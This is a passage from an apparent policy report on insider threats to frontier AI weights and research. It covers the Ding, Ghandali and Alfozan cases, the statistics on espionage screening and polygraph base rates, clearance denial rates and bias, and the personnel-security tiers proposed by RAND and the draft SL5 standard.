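In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on August 20 (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding had applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, but only in late 2023, months after the uploads for which the jury convicted him. The theft convictions stand, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* identifies this question of intent as the difference between the two sets of charges.

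On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property," although his August ruling had described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

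A disorganized employee took thousands of pages over a year from one of the world's best-resourced technology companies. His sentence may not deter someone who expects to earn millions from a start-up. A hosting facility should therefore put more effort into preventing copying than into the threat of prosecution.

Google's monitoring worked faster in another case, if the government's account is correct. In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three Silicon Valley engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali, for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* alleges that they sent confidential data to unauthorized places, including Iran. The charges have not been proven. According to The Stack, Google's systems detected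 Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023, and the company revoked her access that month. The arrests came two and a half years after the alert, so the public can learn about even a successful detection very late.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. He had lived in the United States for more than a decade, held degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley, and had been a permanent resident since 2020. The published accounts of the case do not describe what checks OpenAI made before hiring him.

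On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in a conference room used by executives. According to the criminal complaint, summarized in National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room, and cameras recorded him near it several times. On October 5, they allegedly recorded him entering and checking behind the television. That day, security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI dismissed him.

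Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. His first lawyer stressed this in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) and objected that people were paying too much attention to where his client was born. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6.

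The government has since made broader claims. On November 23 it told the court that it had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens recorded at OpenAI in September, many of which might contain trade secrets. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, prosecutors also reported a photograph of a confidential agreement and frequent contact with people tied to the Saudi government. Metz and Mekelburg reported in October, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, that one contact was a member of the royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI project.

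Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say he has no covert ties to its government and gave investigators access to his phone. They have portrayed him as an overly curious tinkerer, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times. A well-known Saudi engineer looking for a job at home would be expected to have contact with a royal recruiter, so that contact does not establish that anyone directed him.

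A magistrate judge refused bail in October, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay whatever the court asked, so Alfozan would have had little to lose by fleeing. In November Judge Chhabria, who had also tried Ding, questioned whether the government could keep holding Alfozan on this charge without disclosing evidence of a more serious one. The court then released him on a $1 million bond, and the trial is expected in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

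If the allegations are true, OpenAI swept the room several weeks too late. Investigators believed someone planted the device around September 28, but prosecutors now describe recordings from throughout the month, so either the device was there earlier or there were others. Prosecutors say Alfozan's phone held photographs of another recorder and of television panels in other rooms, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

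Access to company information may have mattered as much as access to the room. Prosecutors say Alfozan used an internal AI tool to look up which executives would meet Saudi ministers. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work, including model weights, in separate places with strict access controls.

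OpenAI said in October that it had seen no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data. This is the company's own assessment and predates the November filing, but it is consistent with the charge. Strict controls on the weights would not protect conversations about them, and a recording of staff discussing who has access to them could help an outsider choose whom to approach.

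### Why prosecuted cases are a biased sample

Prosecutors see only the insiders who get caught, and careless insiders are easier to catch. Suppose that 50 careless and 50 careful insiders copy files, and that employers catch 20 percent of the careless ones and 2 percent of the careful ones. They would catch ten careless insiders and one careful one. Anyone who studied only those 11 would conclude that about nine in ten insiders are careless, when the true share is half.

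Investigators also choose whom to look at. If they examine scientists from one country ten times as often as others, they will find about ten times as many offenders among them, even if both groups offend at the same rate. Many of the university and laboratory cases here involve people born in China because the government was looking for Chinese espionage. Those cases can't be used to estimate how common insider theft is among Chinese researchers compared with anyone else, and Lee's prosecution shows what can happen when officials use them that way.

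Undercover operations distort the sample differently. Mascheroni and Oakley dealt with FBI agents posing as buyers, so their convictions show that they were willing to sell but give little evidence of how a real intelligence service would find and handle a laboratory employee.

Some cases never reach a criminal court. Bruce Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him over the anthrax letters, and Edward Snowden went to Russia. Universities may just close an account, as Harvard did. Companies may prefer a civil suit, or keep quiet to protect their reputation. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over secrets allegedly taken by a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to steal anything (Reuters, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The ruling did not settle what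 Li did.

The government may also avoid a trial that would reveal more secrets than the defendant did. This risk was one of the pressures in the Lee case. Prosecutors rarely charge people for honest mistakes, so the table below does not include careless insiders.

The table lists the checks each person had passed before the events, how the case came to light and how it ended. The last column gives the missing control judged, in hindsight, to have mattered most. For people who have only been charged, that judgment assumes the allegations are true.

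| Person and post | Vetting | How it came to light | Outcome | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen Ho Lee, code developer, Los Alamos | Q clearance | File search after an inquiry into a different leak | Guilty plea to 1 of 59 counts; 278 days served | Second person's approval for copying |
| Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, former physicist, Los Alamos | Clearance while employed | FBI undercover operation | Guilty plea; five years | None could cover what he remembered |
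| Roy Oakley, contractor's laborer, Oak Ridge | Clearance implied by his work | FBI undercover operation | Guilty plea; six years | Inventory of scrap and exit searches |
| Jianyu Huang, scientist, Sandia | No classified access | Inquiry that included a false answer about a trip | Guilty plea to false statement and transporting stolen property; a year and a day | Control of laptops taken abroad |
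| Turab Lookman, physicist, Los Alamos | Clearance | Questions about a Chinese recruitment program | Guilty plea to one false statement; probation and fine | Independent check of outside posts |
| Ji Chaoqun, graduate student, Chicago | Student visa; Army questionnaire | Investigation of his Chinese contact | Convicted of acting as an agent of China; eight years, then exchanged | Independent check of foreign contacts |
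| Zaosong Zheng, visiting student, Boston | Visa | Airport luggage search | Guilty plea to false statements; 87 days served | Inventory of samples |
| Haizhou Hu, visiting researcher, Virginia | Visa | Airport device search | Charges dropped | Clear record of permitted access |
| Denis Baykov and colleagues, engineers, Sarov | Presumably state vetting | Alarm on an outside connection | Baykov fined; colleagues reportedly convicted | Review of computing tasks |
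| Unnamed users, US university clusters | Computing account | University inquiries into mining | Access withdrawn; no charges reported | Review of computing tasks |
| Linwei Ding, engineer, Google | Not described | Questioned upload, then news of his start-up | Convicted of trade secret theft; espionage counts overturned; one day under a year; appeal pending | Suspension of access after the first alert |
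| Samaneh Ghandali, engineer, Google, and two others | Not described | Google's monitoring | Charged only | Unclear before trial |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, engineer, OpenAI | Not described | Device found in a conference room | Charged with interception only; pleaded not guilty | Earlier room sweeps; limits on internal searches |

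## How often screening finds an insider, and how often it accuses the innocent

Judging a screening method requires knowing what share of insiders it detects and what share of honest people it wrongly flags. Nobody has measured either share for the US clearance system as a whole, partly because insiders who pass and never get caught leave no record. Researchers have instead studied spies the government caught, most of whom it had previously cleared.

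### Spies with clearances

The Defense Department founded the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986, in response to the John Walker spy case. The center keeps a database of American spies. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, Herbig (2017) used press accounts, books and other public sources to analyze the 209 people in the database who had committed espionage or closely related offenses since 1947. They include some people no court convicted, such as defectors. The table groups the offenders by when they began.

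| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 51 | 50 | 37 | 138 |
| Stopped before passing on any information | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 |
| Money was the only or main motive | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties were the only or main motive | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |

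About two-thirds of the offenders held a clearance when they began spying, so the government had already investigated and approved them. Sixty-two had no clearance, and Herbig could not establish the status of the remaining nine. Among those without a clearance, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access to secrets, and ten relied on what they remembered from an earlier job. The share without a clearance rose from 18 percent in the earliest group to 43 percent in the latest. This does not mean that vetting improved, because prosecutors now bring more cases over leaks, export violations and work for foreign governments, and many cases of the last two kinds involve no classified information.

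Herbig's tables do not show how many of the 138 decided to spy only after the government had cleared them. At least one decided earlier, since Cuba recruited Ana Montes before she became an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. An earlier edition of the study looked separately at the 11 most recent spies. Nine had clearances, and three of those nine had hidden parts of their past, invented an identity or used false documents when they applied, according to The Washington Times (2008). The other six may have decided to spy after they were cleared, but nine people are too few to support a general rate.

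Of the 155 offenders who passed on information, 56 spied for at least five years. That includes 41 percent of those who began before 1990 and 25 percent of those who began later. Herbig considers the decline good news for counterintelligence. Some of it may result from the study ending in 2015, since someone who started in 2008 and went undetected for ten years could not appear in it.

Money was the most common motive in every period, but since 1990 divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, have been almost as common. Many offenders had several motives. Money was at least part of the motive for 37 of the 67 who began after 1990, even though about two-thirds of those whose pay is known received nothing.

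The center updated this work with *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), which covers 83 people who took Defense Department material without permission, whether or not it was classified. All were arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017, so many are probably in Herbig's database too. Most of their thefts lasted less than two years, and nearly all ended within ten. Money was again the most common motive, followed by ideology. Jaros and colleagues write that people rarely join an organization intending to harm it, but they cite earlier research for this and did not measure it themselves.

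They also compared what each person did before arrest with the 13 guidelines that adjudicators use. The most common matches were for foreign influence, foreign preference, personal conduct and the handling of protected information. Money trouble, alcohol and drugs were among the least common. A credit check might therefore have missed many people who stole for money, although public sources may not have reported their debts.

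A second set of warning signs, taken from behavioral threat assessment, worked better. This method for preventing violence looks at a person's communications, interests, planning and recent life events, and at whether other people are worried. Of the 83 offenders, 65 (78 percent) showed at least one of these signs. Nearly a quarter had told someone other than an accomplice or a foreign contact what they were doing, and in 32 cases someone had noticed worrying behavior.

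That 78 percent does not show how often other employees display the same signs, because the analysis did not include employees who had done nothing wrong. One sign is a major life event, which most people go through sooner or later. If 40 percent of honest employees showed at least one sign, a laboratory with 1,000 staff would have about 400 people to investigate and perhaps no insider among them.

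### The base-rate problem

Suppose that a share p of the staff are insiders. A check flags a share s of the insiders, called the detection rate, and a share f of everyone else, called the false-alarm rate. The share of flagged people who really are insiders is then:

s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

The numerator is the share of all staff who are insiders and are flagged. The denominator adds the share who are honest but flagged by mistake. When insiders are rare, the base rate p is close to zero and 1 − p is close to one, so even with a modest false-alarm rate, the check flags far more honest people than insiders.

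The best-known example concerns the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, uses a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If the test caught 80 percent of spies and wrongly flagged 16 percent of honest employees, eight spies would fail, along with 1,598 of the 9,990 honest employees. About one in 200 of the 1,606 people who failed would be a spy, and two spies would pass.

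An agency could fail fewer honest people by requiring stronger signs of deception. At the same overall accuracy, a threshold strict enough to fail only about 40 honest employees would catch two of the ten spies and clear the other eight. Decision makers therefore have to choose between missing most spies and, as the National Research Council described it, stalling or sacrificing the careers of many loyal employees or spending heavily to investigate them all.

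These figures assume a more accurate polygraph than the National Research Council typically found in its review of laboratory data. On the council's accuracy index, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the example corresponds to roughly 0.90, but the median in the review was 0.86. At 0.86, catching eight of the ten spies would mean failing about 2,460 honest employees, assuming the usual bell-curve model of test scores.

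Most polygraph research tested people about a specific event, such as a mock theft. Polygraphs do much better than chance in such cases, but they are far from perfect. A screening examiner has to ask general questions about things that may never have happened, which makes the answers harder to interpret. In *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the news release for its polygraph study, the National Academies said the government should not rely on polygraphs to screen current or prospective employees.

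The same arithmetic applies to any check at a computing center. Suppose 300 people work there, one in 1,000 people of this kind is an insider, and the check is as accurate as the polygraph in the example:

(0.80 × 0.001) / (0.80 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) = 0.0008 / 0.16064 ≈ 0.5 percent

The check would flag about 48 of the center's 300 people, and each flagged person would have a 0.498 percent chance of being an insider. There is a 79 percent chance that everyone flagged would be honest, mainly because a center of this size would usually have no insider. For half of the flagged people to be insiders, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 16 percent to about 0.08 percent, or one honest employee in 1,250.

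An estimate of one insider per 1,000 staff may be too high. Herbig found 37 people with clearances who began spying in the 26 years from 1990, or about 1.4 a year. Roughly four million people hold clearances, so that is about one in three million each year. The true rate must be higher, because some spies escape notice and her count leaves out most employees who steal for a rival company. But if one in 100,000 staff were insiders, only about one in 20,000 people flagged by screening would be an insider.

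At the center, a flag raises the chance that someone is an insider from one in 1,000 to about one in 200, which could justify a closer look at their file transfers but not a dismissal. Records searches avoid part of the problem because someone can verify what they find, but nobody can look up whether a nervous response to a polygraph question was a lie.

### The Department of Energy's polygraph program

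The Department of Energy had no polygraph screening program until 1999. That March, as the Wen Ho Lee case became public, it began planning one for about 800 employees, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2003). In October, Congress made testing compulsory and extended it to 13,000 employees with access to sensitive and classified information. A year later, Congress raised the number to about 20,000. At a false-alarm rate of 16 percent, about 3,200 honest employees would fail if all were tested. The Department could have reduced false alarms by requiring stronger evidence to fail someone, but more spies would then have passed.

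In April 2003, six months after the National Research Council announced its findings, the Department of Energy proposed keeping its existing polygraph rules. The Department's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2005) replaced that proposal in January 2005, and the final rule, *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), took effect on October 30, 2006.

The final rule made a counterintelligence evaluation the main check. Applicants for certain high-risk positions must go through one, and people already in those positions must do so every five years. The rule ended polygraph screening without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The current eCFR text still allows polygraph tests as part of the evaluation, and polygraph tests about a specific event.

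Testing fewer people, chosen for a reason, raises the base rate of spies among those tested. Suppose a review of files could narrow the 10,000 employees in the council's example to 200, including eight of the ten spies. The same polygraph would then fail about six spies and 31 honest employees, so about one in six of those who failed would be a spy, compared with one in 200 when everyone was tested. This approach depends on the review, which misses two spies in this case and could miss more in practice.

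Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Russia, did not pass a routine polygraph test in October 1995. The result prompted an investigation, and the FBI arrested him 13 months later. But Aldrich Ames, another CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

### Does screening deter people?

Supporters of screening argue that it does more than catch spies. Someone with a serious crime to hide may never apply for a job that requires an investigation, and an employee who expects another check in five years may resist temptation. Screening also keeps out people with visible risks, such as a recent conviction for stealing trade secrets.

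The argument about visible risks holds however common or rare spies are, but it is limited. Among the 83 Defense Department offenders, the visible problems that ordinary checks look for, such as drug use and debt, were less common than foreign ties and careless or dishonest conduct at work, which campus checks seldom reveal.

The National Research Council accepted that polygraph tests might deter misconduct and prompt people to admit it. It found many anecdotes about admissions but no direct scientific evidence that the tests were useful for either purpose.

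Databases of spies do not include people whom screening deterred, so researchers cannot count them. The spies in the databases were evidently willing to take risks. At least 13 of those who began spying after 1990 contacted a foreign embassy to offer their services, although the press had widely reported that the FBI watches embassies. This shows only that some people ignore a known danger of detection.

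A before-and-after comparison would not settle the question either. Herbig's database contains about three new offenders a year nationwide. Even if the Department of Energy's polygraph program had halved the risk of espionage at its laboratories, there would have been too few known cases there to show it.

Deterrence also makes the base-rate problem worse. If screening discourages insiders from applying, they make up a smaller share of applicants, and an even larger share of the people it flags are honest. Some honest people will stay away too, because they dislike intrusive questions or fear a mistake that could end their careers. A university that competes with companies for AI researchers would notice this loss of applicants sooner than any reduction in theft.

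### How often the government refuses a clearance

The US government does not publish a single denial rate, and the figures that exist vary widely. For fiscal year 2014, the intelligence agencies reported these rates for new applicants:

| Agency | Share of applicants denied |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency | 9.2% |
| National Reconnaissance Office | 7.4% |
| CIA | 6.5% |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | 3.9% |
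| FBI | 0.1% |

The second and fourth figures come from C4ISRNET's *NSA, NGA lead in clearance rejection* (2015). The other three come from the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that follows government secrecy. It notes a warning from ODNI, the intelligence director's office, that agencies count denials differently. An FBI applicant is almost certainly not 90 times as likely to be trustworthy as an NSA applicant, so the differences probably reflect how and when each agency records a refusal.

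Later figures are even harder to interpret. *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a post on a job board for cleared workers, reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency decided 836,461 cases in fiscal year 2021 and denied or revoked 1,810, about 0.2 percent. Those cases include decisions about federal employment and identity cards as well as clearances. In December 2025, GAO found that more than 60 percent of the data it reviewed on the clearance process, such as its speed and the number of investigations, were unreliable, so better denial figures may not come soon.

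A high denial rate does not show that an agency is good at stopping insiders. If one in 1,000 NSA applicants meant to do harm and the agency refused them all, they would still make up only about 1 percent of the people it turned away. Many of the others may have had debts, used drugs or lied on the form, which are legitimate reasons to refuse a clearance but do not make someone a spy. No published figure shows how many of the rejected applicants would have been trustworthy employees.

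### Unequal treatment

Screening errors can also be more common for some groups than others. The clearance process does not collect data on race at any stage, according to RAND's *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* (2021). Agencies collect this data when hiring but keep it separate, so researchers would have to link the two sets of records to compare denial rates by race.

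RAND instead looked for points where bias could affect Black applicants. Answers to questions about debts, drug use and arrests can reflect differences in how lenders and the police treat people. Investigators and adjudicators may trust applicants who resemble themselves, look for evidence that confirms a first impression, or judge individuals by beliefs about their group. RAND's *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce* adds that the wording of the forms and guidelines could contribute, and that training covers cognitive bias but does not prepare staff to deal fairly with applicants from different backgrounds. Both studies identify ways bias could arise, which is weaker evidence than a measured difference in outcomes.

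A hosting facility could measure its own screening record if it planned to from the start. PERSEREC designed a Navy study that compares racial and ethnic groups, and men and women, on outcomes such as letters proposing a denial, final decisions, and suspensions of access. A center with 300 staff would have too few refusals for a meaningful comparison, but several facilities could pool their records.

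A long delay can harm an applicant as much as a denial, since someone who waits two years may lose the job without appearing in the denial statistics. Official figures on processing times cover only the fastest 90 percent of applicants, and in 2022 ODNI was reviewing the slowest 10 percent, according to Government Executive's *Is the Security Clearance Process Keeping Diverse Candidates from Fed Jobs?* (2022). ODNI also planned to consider whether polygraph examiners needed more training on race and ethnicity.

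Questions about foreign ties affect AI research most, and officials have some reason to ask them. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* reports that 39 percent of the 148 spies in a Defense Department database covering 1945 to 1998 had foreign relatives, a substantially higher share than among cleared staff in general. Among those whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited, the share was 70 percent. But in most cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and most of the relatives lived in or came from friendly countries.

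*Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) found that offenders since 1990 were more often naturalized citizens with foreign ties than earlier offenders were. But 65 percent of American spies were native-born, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the study. Some of the increase may come from where investigators chose to look.

Having a foreign relative is weak evidence that a person is an insider. Suppose that 10 percent of honest staff have foreign relatives, that 39 percent of insiders do, and that one in 1,000 staff is an insider. By the base-rate formula, about 0.4 percent of the staff with foreign relatives are then insiders. In an AI research group where half the honest members have family abroad, having a foreign relative would not help identify an insider.

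## What AI companies do and what proposed security standards ask

AI companies already face the insider risk that a hosting facility would take on, because many of their employees work close to frontier weights. They publish a good deal about their technical controls but little about how they screen staff, so outsiders rely on a few policy documents, court cases and press reports. RAND and the SL5 Task Force have proposed how companies should vet and monitor people at each level of security. Neither group is sure that a company can vet people well enough without the government's help.

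### What the companies publish

In May 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, amended its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that ties its safeguards to what its models can do. Under the amended policy, the security standard for its most capable model at the time covered "basic" insider risk, meaning employees who had no access to the systems that process the weights and could not request it. The standard did not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who had such access or could request it for a limited time, or insiders working for a state. About a week later, Anthropic announced that it had put the standard into effect.

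By that definition, a system administrator who looked after Claude's weights at a national laboratory would be a sophisticated insider. A facility that only matched Anthropic's standard would therefore not be promised protection against the people with the most access. However, the policy required Anthropic to document how a model would meet the standard in a partner's environment, so the company would have had to examine a hosting facility's safeguards before sending it the weights.

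The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability a model might reach. For several capabilities it recommends SL2, which RAND defined without covering insiders. OpenAI's June 2024 account of its research systems describes the rule that several people must approve access to weights, and is mainly about technical controls.

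The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other technology companies had tightened their checks on staff and applicants because they feared Chinese espionage. The companies do not appear to have published what those checks include, which findings would disqualify someone, or whether they repeat the checks after hiring. A university that wanted to match a developer's screening of its administrators would have to ask the developer privately.

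### Access inside OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Reuters gave an unusually detailed account of internal access at OpenAI, in a report carried by NDTV. Unnamed people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that some employees had raised security concerns with its leaders and board since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

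Employees could see so much of the company's code because OpenAI kept most of it in one main repository. Its size and complexity may once have discouraged a thief, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the isolated environments where researchers test new models, and that employees often modified these tools without anyone checking the changes.

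OpenAI disputes part of this account. It says its main repository does not contain the weights or all of its code, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. A spokesperson said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states. Two people told Reuters that a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had recently taken charge of securing internal systems. One of them said he had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to that work in August.

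The two accounts can both be true, because employees with broad access to code may still have no access to weights. The reporting is weaker evidence on vetting, since the concerns Reuters described were all about how much any employee could see once hired, not how OpenAI chose its staff. Internal AI tools, like the one Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly used to look up executives' meetings, can widen that access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase can show an employee material the company meant to keep from them.

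Outsiders can also get an employee's access without being hired, by breaking into the employee's account. Vetting the employee gives no protection once that happens. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems including the main repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

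Outside estimates of how secure AI developers are come from people with contacts at the companies, not from audits. Lisa Thiergart, first author of the draft SL5 standard, said in *Security*, a talk on securing data centers and weights, that she thought most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that some very advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4. She said nobody states this publicly. If she is right, most leading developers are still working toward SL3, the first level at which RAND takes insiders into account.

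### Personnel measures at each RAND level

For weights, RAND (2024) limited how many people could have each kind of access at SL3 and advised companies to set up insider-threat programs. Its later study, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (July 2026), covers the ideas behind the models and gives a fuller list of measures for staff. It defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same five classes of attacker. Each includes everything the same-numbered SL requires for weights, plus further measures to protect the ideas. The table lists the main personnel measures each level adds.

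| Level | Personnel measures added |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | None |
| ISL2 | Security training; exit procedures for departing staff; protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Background screening for sensitive roles; random spot checks; software that learns each user's normal behavior; a separate nondisclosure agreement for each restricted area of research |
| ISL4 | Surveillance that combines building entries, travel, meetings and communications; approval for foreign travel; disclosure of relationships that could lead to coercion; compulsory vacations and job rotation; review of publications; searches on leaving secure areas |
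| ISL5 | Government-cleared staff, or an equivalent check; no remote work; stricter travel limits; possibly living on site |

RAND introduces exit procedures one security level before background screening. This order makes sense because the experts RAND consulted thought that even amateur attackers could exploit former employees. It would also suit universities, where people leave often and closing an account costs less than screening the person who holds it.

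Screening at ISL3 is modest. A commercial or government service runs background checks on people in roles such as security or sensitive research, and RAND does not specify what the service should look for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could reach this level within an ordinary corporate structure, as defense contractors and other regulated businesses already do.

ISL4 would affect employees' private lives as well as their work. The security team would compare data on where employees travel, whom they meet and what they write, and investigate changes from their usual patterns. Compulsory vacations come from banking, where a colleague who takes over someone's duties for two weeks may notice transactions that only the absent person could explain. In a computing center, a substitute administrator might likewise find an account or a scheduled transfer that nobody had approved.

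Even at ISL4, RAND does not expect screening to find a candidate whom a foreign state has prepared and placed. It relies instead on dividing research into compartments, so that such a person could steal only part of it. Cleared staff at ISL5 would be a more direct but still imperfect defense. Compartments protect weights less well, because anyone who has to handle the complete file can take it. Two-person control is the equivalent protection for weights.

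The ISL5 rule would limit access to people in a single country's clearance system, such as cleared US citizens, and bar routine sharing with foreign staff. RAND allows "an equivalent verification process" as an alternative but does not define it. The alternative matters a great deal to companies that employ many foreigners.

These lists are expert judgment, and few of the experts specialized in threats from people. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 study, two of whom specialized in insider threats. For the 2026 study, three of the 20 workshop participants had expertise in human-intelligence attacks. The workshop participants overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and recruitment were primary risks. They disagreed over whether measures that slow research are worthwhile, and RAND leaves that decision to each organization.

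### The five tiers of the draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues propose that an organization assign each position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and security-critical systems, and review the assignments every year. The lowest level covers ordinary corporate access, and the highest covers "custodians," the few people who handle the weights.

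| Tier | Vetting | Monitoring | Conditions the person accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form; rescreening every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Nondisclosure agreement; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form; more frequent rescreening | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form; more frequent again | More intensive | Also reports foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
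| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and references | More intensive again | Also accepts two-person approval; gives notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4; rescreening every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on the isolated systems | Also special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86," modeled on the government's security clearance questionnaire. Everyone fills it out, including people in the lowest tier. The company then checks the answers against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. It must also rescreen anyone who moves to a higher tier or whose monitoring raises a concern. People who start work before their vetting is finished need extra restrictions in the meantime.

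The rescreening would take a lot of work. Suppose a facility has 250 staff in SenL-1, the lowest tier, and 50 in SenL-5, the highest. Each year it would rescreen about 167 people in SenL-1 and 46 in SenL-5, or about four a week in total. Most university centers don't recheck anyone after hiring, so they would need permanent staff for this work.

The draft also reduces how many people need the higher tiers. Where the weights are held, only tested and cryptographically signed programs could run, and nobody could type commands interactively. Researchers would develop their code elsewhere on the isolated network and submit it. A student who studies a model's internal workings could run an approved experiment without being able to open the weight file, but she would lose the quick trial and error that such research usually depends on.

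Suppliers' staff are also assigned to tiers. The insider-threat team must include staff from information security, personnel security, human resources, legal and physical security. It can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear, a power Google needed in the Linwei Ding case.

The table cannot show exactly how the tiers differ because the definitions, the criteria for refusing someone and the thresholds for investigating an alert are in a separate SenL Framework Document, which the Task Force does not appear to have published. Until it does, two companies could both claim to follow the draft while disqualifying people for different reasons. The federal standard for controlled unclassified information has the same weakness.

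The draft is at version 0.1. Its acknowledgments include the chief information security officer of OpenAI and the deputy chief information security officer of Anthropic, but Thiergart and colleagues note that contributing does not imply endorsing the whole document. Neither company has announced that it uses the tiers.

### Private or government vetting

In the March 2026 version, Thiergart and colleagues called the tiers the strongest feasible private substitute for a government clearance, but left open whether any private substitute was good enough. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the draft on June 4. The Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which appears to be the later wording of the screening control, sets out two ways to vet people with unescorted access to the areas holding the weights. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates them and decides. The other is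 the SenL system, run by the companies. The Task Force is still developing both.

A company can start private vetting on its own. The vetting can cover foreign citizens, who almost never qualify for a security clearance, and can weigh risks that federal adjudicators tend to ignore, such as an administrator's plans to join a competitor.

Private vetting is limited mainly by the records a company can see. A commercial vendor can't search the government's intelligence files, foreign travel data or terrorism records, so the company may have no way to find out if an applicant leaves a foreign employer off the form. Companies also have less power to discourage lying. An applicant who lies on a private form would normally lose only the job, while lying on the government's SF-86 is a federal crime. Prosecutors won false-statement convictions against Turab Lookman of Los Alamos and the Chicago student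 Ji Chaoqun, who was also convicted on other charges.

A company also vets people its own managers want to hire, often in competition with other companies. It would hold a detailed file on every employee's debts, relatives and past conduct. These files could attract intruders like those who stole vetting files from the Office of Personnel Management.

Government vetting avoids several of these problems. The Task Force considers it the stronger option, and a government adjudicator has no stake in filling the job. Applicants also get a fixed procedure, which at the Department of Energy includes a hearing before a judge. But about two-thirds of the Americans in the Defense Department's database of spies had clearances when they began spying, so considerable risk remains even with this check.

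The harder problem is legal authority. Thiergart and colleagues name three possible routes:

- A company could take on a classified contract, but a custodian who handled only unclassified weights would still not qualify for a clearance.
- Agencies could share information with a company, for example by comparing applicants' names with intelligence records. They would need rules on what they may reveal and to whom.
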